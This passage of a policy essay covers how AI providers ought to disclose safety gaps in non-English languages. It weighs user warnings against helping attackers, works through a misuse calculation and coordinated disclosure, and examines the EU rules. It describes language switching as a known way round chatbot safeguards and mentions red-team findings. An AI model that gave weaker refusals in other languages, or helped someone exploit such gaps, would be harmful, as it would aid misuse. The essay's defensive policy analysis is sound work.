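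Regular reports still help show whether gaps close over time. The DSA template helps because every published version must stay online for at least five years. But a new gap needs its own reporting deadline. The provider could report it to the regulator and business customers within 14 days of confirming it, and warn users on the same day if the gap concerns ordinary advice. The warning should stay up until a new test shows the repair worked. If the provider could remove it on the promised repair date, a missed deadline would leave users without a warning while the chatbot was still unsafe.

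Companies need to publish Article 42(2) reports in only one official EU language of their choice, so TikTok could disclose in German that it lacks Maltese-language moderators. This may be acceptable for a report to regulators and researchers, but a warning about Pashto answers must be in Pashto to be useful to most of the people it should protect.

The warning also has to appear where users will see it. Few users read a company's transparency page, so the chatbot should display the warning when someone asks a health question in Pashto. A professional translator should write it, because the company has found that its model is unreliable in that language. A regulator could make this easier by publishing a small set of standard warnings, on topics such as health, legal advice and emergencies, in many languages. Companies would then have no reason to delay a warning while they looked for a translator.

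### How to stop providers from avoiding knowledge

A duty to disclose only known gaps gives providers a reason not to look for others. A company that tests 40 languages might have to publish ten embarrassing results, while a competitor that tests only English publishes none. The careful company would look worse and might lose customers, even if its chatbot were safer.

The "untested" status is the simplest remedy. The competitor would have to publish a long list of languages in which it knew nothing about its product's safety, and a hospital choosing between the two companies could see which one had done the testing. This would influence professional buyers more than ordinary users. For languages with many users, the law would also need the explicit duty to test, because some companies would willingly leave Arabic marked "untested" for years.

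A provider would gain little by not testing if a reproducible report from a university were enough to make a gap count as known. It would probably prefer to find the gap first and have a repair ready. Random spot checks by regulators would give it another reason to test.

Under the DSA, the maximum fine for breaking the main rules is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, but the maximum for giving the Commission misleading information in reply to a request is 1%. A new law should not expose a company to a larger fine for admitting a gap than for hiding it. Legislators could reserve the highest fines for concealment and exempt a company from fines for merely having a gap if it reports the gap promptly and repairs it on time. The exemption should not protect the company from claims by people its chatbot has harmed.

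Keeping test questions secret and reporting how often models refuse harmless requests would make it harder for providers to improve their results without making their products safer.

### How to keep small languages available

A provider might respond to the duty by dropping small languages such as Maltese from its list of supported languages, but this would not exempt it if the duty depended on actual use. LinkedIn's interface supports 15 official EU languages, but its report gave moderation figures for 22, so a duty limited to interface languages would have left out at least seven.

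The provider could instead block Maltese. Some users would switch to English, but those who couldn't would lose the service. The risk of blocking is greatest if the law sets a pass mark, because a company that can't reach it in Maltese would have no other lawful option. A disclosure duty would let the company keep offering a chatbot with a known gap, provided it warned people honestly.

Testing costs are unlikely to justify dropping support for an official EU language. At two minutes per answer, one person could grade 500 answers in about 17 hours. With two graders and a repeat test, the work would take less than two weeks of one person's time for each type of harm. Writing good questions costs more, but public bodies could pay for them once and share them with every provider, except for some kept for surprise tests.

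For a language with few qualified graders, the law could let a provider test less often or share results with competitors that use the same model. It could also require the provider to give several months' notice and publish its reasons before blocking a language. A government or university might then offer to help with testing, and an aid agency would have time to find another service for its Maltese or Pashto speakers.

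## Whether disclosure protects users or helps attackers

Disclosing that a chatbot is less safe in one language warns users but may also help people who want to misuse it. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how many of those people would have found the gap anyway, whether they can use it, and how quickly the provider can fix it.

### The case for secrecy

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon has to find a language in which its safeguards fail, and a published list would save them the search. Most would-be abusers are not security researchers. Some have never thought of switching languages, and others gave up after a refusal or two. Both groups could learn from a table of unsafe response rates that switching languages is worth trying.

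Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a risky publication most helps people with intermediate skill, who fall in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. People with very little skill can't use what they read, and the most skilled could have worked it out for themselves. Information that is very easy to use, such as the name of a language with weak safeguards, widens the zone to include amateurs.

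Fixing the gap may also be slow, especially in a language the model handles very poorly, and a fix can't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who has read the notice can exploit the gap until it is fixed.

Disclosing a weakness in one product can expose other products to attack. Many developers rely on English-centred safety data, so prompts in a language that get past one chatbot's safeguards may also get past a competitor's, and the competitor may not have started fixing the problem.

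Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask which publication rule they would choose for the whole field. They reject the excuse, which testers sometimes give, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every tester published every gap because others were doing so, abusers would have an up-to-date guide to each new model.

### The case for openness

Keeping a safety gap secret helps only if attackers would struggle to find it themselves. A determined abuser can probably find gaps between languages without help, because translation is free and switching languages has been a publicly known way past safeguards since 2023.

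Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, explains that a hidden defence works best against a first attack, when the attackers know nothing about it. It works much less well if they can easily attack again and learn from each failure, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. A chatbot is similar, since a person whose request is refused loses only a few seconds. Providers can make repeated attempts harder by suspending accounts that keep asking about nerve agents, but they can't do this to someone who runs a model on their own computer.

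Ordinary users don't search for weaknesses, and the Pashto speaker with chest pain never sees the English answer. The aid agency that offers the chatbot may have no staff who read Pashto, and the regulator may not either. Keeping the gap secret therefore hides it mainly from the people who could act on a warning.

Publication also puts pressure on the provider to fix gaps. When only the provider knows about a gap in a small language, it weighs fixing that gap against everything else its staff could fix. Once hospitals and journalists know, the provider loses sales if it leaves the gap open. Swire's later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, points out that companies choose between secrecy and openness for competitive reasons as well as security ones. When a provider asks for secrecy about its own product, outsiders have trouble telling which reason it is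 acting on.

A warning is less useful to people who have no alternative. Shevlane and Dafoe make this point about fake text. Some researchers had proposed simply to "warn society" to trust less of what it reads, and they reply that such advice can leave people with a problem they can't solve. An undocumented patient who reads only Pashto may be in that position. But even this patient is better off knowing that the herbal remedies are unreliable, and an aid agency can do much more with the warning, such as having a linguist check the answers.

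### How a language gap differs from a software bug

Swire separates how much a disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders. Combining the two gives four cases:

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Open source: publish | Public domain: publication changes little |
| Helps attackers a lot | Information sharing: tell selected defenders | Military: keep secret |

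Poor health advice in Pashto fits the open source category, because attackers have little use for knowing about it and many people can protect themselves once they know. A gap that gives access to weapons instructions fits the information sharing category, because the provider needs to know about it to repair it and the regulator needs to know too, but the public can do almost nothing with the information.

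Swire's conclusion supports this division. Secrecy suits an army because it knows its soldiers and can order them to adopt a better defence. Disclosure is more useful when there are many defenders who can't be given orders and can't be informed without also informing attackers. The provider of a hosted chatbot is in something like the army's position, since it can change the safeguards for every user without explaining why. Patients, clinics and aid agencies are scattered and hard to reach in private, and each must decide what to do.

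Shevlane and Dafoe are more doubtful about openness in AI. They wrote after OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics of that decision borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish flaws after warning the company. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that publication often works well there. A company can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw even if nobody publishes it.

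Their counterexample is a method, published by a researcher in 2003, for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Burglars could use the method at once, but owners all over the world would have had to change their locks one building at a time, at great expense.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw, because it exploits habits that nobody can patch. For instance, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse "in a significant fraction of cases".

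That argument applies only partly to language gaps. The weakness is in the product, and the provider can update a hosted chatbot centrally, as it would a website. But retraining usually lowers the rate of unsafe responses without bringing it to zero, whereas a good patch removes a bug altogether. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals" of a system or can be fixed with a superficial change, and for language gaps this varies. A hosted chatbot that understands Polish well but refuses too few harmful requests in it has something close to a software bug, while a small downloaded model that hardly understands the language it is answering in has a problem more like the lock.

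### A simple model of misuse

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on whether abusers would have found the gap on their own.

Take a group of people who would misuse a gap if they knew about it:

- k is the share who would find it without help.
- d is the share of the others who would learn about it from a public notice.
- T₀ is the number of days until repair if nobody publishes the gap.
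- T₁ is the number of days until repair if somebody does.

If each person who knows about the gap misuses it at the same steady rate until the repair, the amount of misuse is proportional to:

without publication: k × T₀

with publication: [k + (1 − k) × d] × T₁

Publication lowers misuse if the second figure is smaller than the first. Rearranged, the condition is:

T₀ ÷ T₁ > 1 + d × (1 − k) ÷ k

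Publication speeds up the repair by the factor on the left side and multiplies the number of abusers who know about the gap by the factor on the right.

Suppose the notice reaches half of the attackers who would not otherwise have known about the gap (d = 0.5). If 80% of attackers would have found it anyway, publication has to make the repair more than 1.125 times as fast to protect users on balance. A repair that would have taken 90 days in private would have to take less than 80, which is plausible. If only 10% would have found it, the repair has to be more than 5.5 times as fast, which means finishing in about 16 days. Few providers could manage that in a language for which they have no reviewers.

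The case for disclosure is therefore stronger when attackers can find a gap with translation and a little patience, and the case for secrecy is stronger when finding it takes unusual knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular dialect's slang. Nobody seems to have measured how much attackers already know about any real gap, so providers are guessing when they say that attackers do or don't already know about one.

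The wording of the notice also changes the result. A notice that reports a serious weakness "in a language other than English" without naming the language still puts pressure on the company but helps abusers much less, so d might be 0.05 instead of 0.5. With k at 0.1, the repair then has to be only 1.45 times faster.

When no one can repair a gap, as with gaps in downloaded copies of a model, T₀ and T₁ are equal. Publishing the gap then increases misuse unless every abuser already knows about it or none reads the notice. Any case for publishing it has to rest on benefits that the calculation leaves out.

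### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's largest omission is the value of warning users. It includes only abusers, so it isn't enough to decide whether to disclose a gap in health advice. If 40,000 people use a chatbot in Pashto each month and the warning leads a few dozen of them to see a doctor in time, that benefit could easily outweigh any help the warning gives abusers, who have little to gain from bad advice about chest pain.

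It also treats all abusers alike. A well-organised group is more likely than a lone amateur to find a gap unaided, and more likely to succeed in building a weapon with what it learns. Weighting abusers by how dangerous they are would therefore give a higher k than counting them equally, which favours openness somewhat. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers. There are many more people with less skill, and a publication changes what they can do far more than what a state can do.

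Abusers share what they find, so the number who know about a gap probably rises with time. One person can post it on a forum, and thousands may know about it a month later. Keeping a gap secret for ninety days may therefore give users much less than three times the protection of keeping it secret for thirty.

Abusers can also find other ways around safeguards. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that safeguards had improved but that every system it tested was still open to some kind of bypass. An abuser who never hears of the gap in one language may therefore get the same help by another route, as may one who loses access when the gap is repaired. This reduces both the harm from publishing any single gap and the benefit of repairing it.

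Finally, the calculation covers one gap at a time. A provider that expects every gap to become public has a reason to test more languages before release, and gaps it repairs before release don't need a notice.

### Private reporting before publication

Computer security has a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a weakness reports it privately and publishes it after a fixed time for repair. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI, traces the practice back three decades and credits much of it to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

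The calculation shows why this is attractive. Assume a repair takes 90 days if no outsider presses for it, 30 days after a private report with a deadline, and 20 days after immediate publication. With d still at 0.5, the table gives the total number of days on which 100 potential abusers could use the gap before the repair.

| Share who find it unaided | No outside pressure | Private report with a deadline | Immediate publication |
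|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7,200 | 2,400 | 1,800 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 10% | 900 | 300 | 1,100 |

In the top row, private reporting allows a third more misuse than publication, but in the bottom row publication allows nearly four times as much as private reporting. A tester who doesn't know how many abusers are aware of the gap would do better to report it privately. But this conclusion depends on the invented repair times. If companies ignored private reports and still took 90 days, the second column would be no better than the first.

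There is some evidence that AI companies respond when they are told about flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. The law firm Burges Salmon describes two cases involving OpenAI. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, which led the company to retrain filters and change its product and policy enforcement.

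Neither case was about language. The flaws that OpenAI fixed in a day were partly conventional software flaws, which can be much quicker to repair than teaching a model to refuse in a language its developers don't speak. The biosecurity case is closer to the language problem, but the testers had deep access that most researchers will never get. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so that work also depends on the companies' continued goodwill.

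Most people who notice a gap have no such arrangement. Barton-Cooper, of the research training programme MATS, and Gleave, head of the research organisation FAR.AI, argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting weaknesses and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. At many of the companies that have a channel but don't mention these risks, a linguist who reports bad answers in Kurdish may reach a security team that expects conventional security problems, such as stolen passwords.

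A reporting channel is also of little use if nobody is ready to handle the reports. The AI Security Institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have suggested principles for programmes that reward or accept reports of safeguard failures, and Professional Security reports their warning that companies may otherwise mishandle them. To prepare for reports of language gaps, a company would need to find someone who can read the examples. If it starts looking for a Twi speaker only after a report arrives, it has less time to fix the problem.

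Coordinated disclosure is harder when several products have the same weakness. *FLARE-AI* calls this a particular challenge for AI and points to Vultron, a formal protocol for coordinating disclosure among several companies. A tester who finds a weapons-related weakness in one chatbot should probably tell the companies that make similar ones before publishing. But each additional company makes a leak more likely, and a company that fixes the weakness in a week may have to keep quiet for months while a slower competitor finishes its fix. A single deadline for all of them limits the delay, and a safety institute could pass on the reports so that the tester doesn't have to negotiate with every company.

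### What the EU's Code of Practice allows

The Code of Practice contains two compromises of this kind, both limited to systemic risks. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when needed to assess or reduce those risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and details whose publication would make their safeguards less effective. A provider could therefore write that its safeguards are "less reliable in some languages" without naming the languages.

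In Zacherl's copy of the Code, Measure 7.7 requires providers to send the AI Office the model report without redactions, except those required by national security law, and to send updates within five business days of confirming them. The Office can then compare this report with the published version. Removing a passage about weapons questions would probably be justified, but the Office could object if the provider had removed only an embarrassing result in Slovenian. Measure 10.2 sets no procedure for objecting, however, and no deadline for restoring the passage.

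Measure 3.5 gives independent external evaluators access to models and bars providers from retaliating against evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must follow the provider's published procedure for responsible disclosure. That procedure must state that the provider "cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days", counted from the day the provider learns of the findings.

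Thirty business days, or about six weeks, could be enough to repair refusals in a language the model knows well, and is certainly enough to block a dangerous topic temporarily. It is probably too short for a language with hardly any qualified reviewers. The Code allows a longer delay when "exceptionally necessary", for example if publication would materially increase systemic risk. A reproducible gap in safeguards against chemical weapons would be a strong candidate, and longer delays may become routine for such gaps.

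The exception has no maximum length, and the measure does not specify who decides whether a case is exceptional. A provider could invoke the exception, leave the gap unfixed and threaten to withdraw the evaluator's protection if the findings are published. The AI Office could prevent this with guidance that requires any provider that asks for more than 30 business days to notify the Office, show what it has done so far and put a temporary block in place.

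The protection may also exclude the people most likely to find language gaps. It applies to independent external evaluators, and the surrounding text is about testers the provider selects using published criteria. A volunteer who notices dangerous answers in Sorani Kurdish while helping refugees might not qualify. Providers could remove the doubt by promising the same protection to anyone who follows the procedure.

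### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers language gaps

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, already requires companies to report some weaknesses within a day. The Act sets security rules for hardware and software. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), and most of its other rules apply from December 2027.

A manufacturer must report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in its product to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the vulnerability, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a corrective measure is available.

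Whether this could cover a language gap depends first on how people use the chatbot. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, under the Commission's guidance of July 2026, the Act covers an app installed on a phone but not a web application used only in a browser, unless the web application supports a covered product. According to Baker McKenzie's *New EU regulation requires cybersecurity for software and smart devices*, the Act would probably apply to the whole of an online service that comes with an app. It could therefore cover a chatbot with a phone app, along with the model behind it, but would not cover an aid agency's browser-only chatbot. The answer is less clear if a small firm's app relies on another company's model. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that remote processing counts only if the manufacturer, or someone under its responsibility, designed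 and developed it.

The Act, published on EUR-Lex, also limits which weaknesses a provider must report. It defines a vulnerability as a flaw "that can be exploited by a cyber threat", which is broad enough that a jailbreak arguably qualifies. But the duty to report begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. The Act's recitals describe such cases as security breaches that affect users or other people. Someone who asks a chatbot a forbidden question in another language has violated the provider's terms of use without breaking into a system. A provider could reasonably conclude that it need not report this, even if the answer was dangerous.

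The recitals also exempt weaknesses that people find in good faith while testing. A university team that discovers a weapons-related gap would not trigger the duty, however serious the gap. Poor health advice is even further outside the duty's scope, because no malicious actor is involved.

One type of language gap is probably covered. If an attacker exploited a weakness that appeared in only one language to make an AI agent in an installed app hand over a user's files, that would be an ordinary security breach, and the company would have 24 hours to send the early warning.

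For other gaps, Article 15 allows anyone to report a vulnerability voluntarily to a CSIRT or ENISA, and under Article 17 reporting itself does not increase that person's liability. This gives researchers an official recipient if a company has no reporting channel. But response teams are used to conventional software flaws and may not know how to handle a report about refusals in Amharic. Orrick notes that the Commission may publish guidance on how the Act interacts with the AI Act, which would be a good place to specify who should receive such reports.

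The Act is more useful as a model for a new duty, because it separates warning people from publishing the weakness. Manufacturers must tell affected users about an exploited vulnerability and explain how to protect themselves, and a CSIRT may do so if the manufacturer doesn't act in time. If no remedy exists yet, authorities share the details only with those who need them. Once a corrective measure is available, ENISA adds the vulnerability to a European database with the manufacturer's agreement.

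A CSIRT can also delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries. For one of the permitted reasons, rules published in April require the CSIRT to share the report if no effective remedy has arrived within 72 hours (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). A similar limit would improve the open-ended exception in Measure 3.5, although 72 hours is far too short to retrain a model and allows only enough time for a temporary block.

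### Different harms, different rules

The case for publishing safety flaws is strongest when the flaw is bad advice to people in trouble. Shevlane and Dafoe note in an appendix that when harm is unintended, the danger comes from defects in the technology, so the main remedy is to fix the technology. The people whom publication might influence are careless users and companies, and it should make them more careful. A clinic that learns that a chatbot misses emergencies in Arabic is less likely to put it in the waiting room, while delaying publication only means that more patients get bad answers.

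If a chatbot fails to direct suicidal users to help when they write in a particular language, those users and the people around them need to know at once not to rely on it and where to turn instead. The warning should leave out the prompts and the harmful answers, which could hurt someone in crisis, but regulators and vetted researchers can have them.

For weapons and large cyberattacks, repair should instead come before public disclosure. The tester should report the gap privately to the provider and the regulator, and the provider should block the topic in the affected language within days. The public should learn about the gap only after someone other than the provider has confirmed the repair. Even then, naming the language could help people abuse other models that still have the same weakness, so the regulator should decide when it is safe to name it.

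| Type of gap | Who should know first | What the public should learn, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Poor medical, legal or crisis advice | Provider, regulator, deployers and users, as nearly as possible at the same time | A warning in the affected language as soon as the provider has confirmed the gap |
| Help with fraud or harassment | Provider and regulator | The language and type of harm after repair or a fixed period, such as 30 business days, whichever comes first |
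| Help with weapons or large cyberattacks | Provider and regulator, then makers of similar models | That a gap existed and how long the repair took; the language only when the regulator considers it safe |

Fraud falls in between because it has many victims whose losses a warning might have prevented, and because fraudsters have a strong incentive to find gaps themselves. A fixed disclosure deadline makes sense for fraud even if the fix is late.

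If a provider announces that its health advice is unsafe in a language, abusers may guess that its refusals are weak in that language too. They could be wrong, as the joint test's mixed results for French show. Still, before publishing the warning, the provider can check its safeguards against weapons requests in that language and block those requests if it has any doubt. This should take days, so it does not justify delaying the warning for months.

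The same difficulty affects a public list of untested languages. A hospital would benefit from knowing which languages a model hasn't been tested in for health or legal advice, and that information is nearly useless to an attacker, but a similar list for weapons could encourage attackers to try those languages. A provider could publish the health and legal list and give the weapons list only to the regulator, which could then require extra filtering for dangerous topics in every language on it.

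Notices to business customers need similar care, since a large provider may have many thousands of customers and anything it tells them all will probably leak. An aid agency needs to know exactly what is wrong with its chatbot's health answers in Pashto. But a firm whose chatbot has a gap in its weapons safeguards only needs to be told to switch on a new filter by a certain date, and the provider can explain why later.

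Confidential reporting prevents the public from judging whether a company deals with serious gaps promptly. Providers could partly address this by publishing yearly totals. A provider might report, for example, that it had repaired three weapons-related gaps in languages other than English, in 4, 11 and 60 days, and that one was still open. Abusers would learn almost nothing from such figures. Regulators would get measured repair times they currently lack, and could use them to set the deadline for the next private report.
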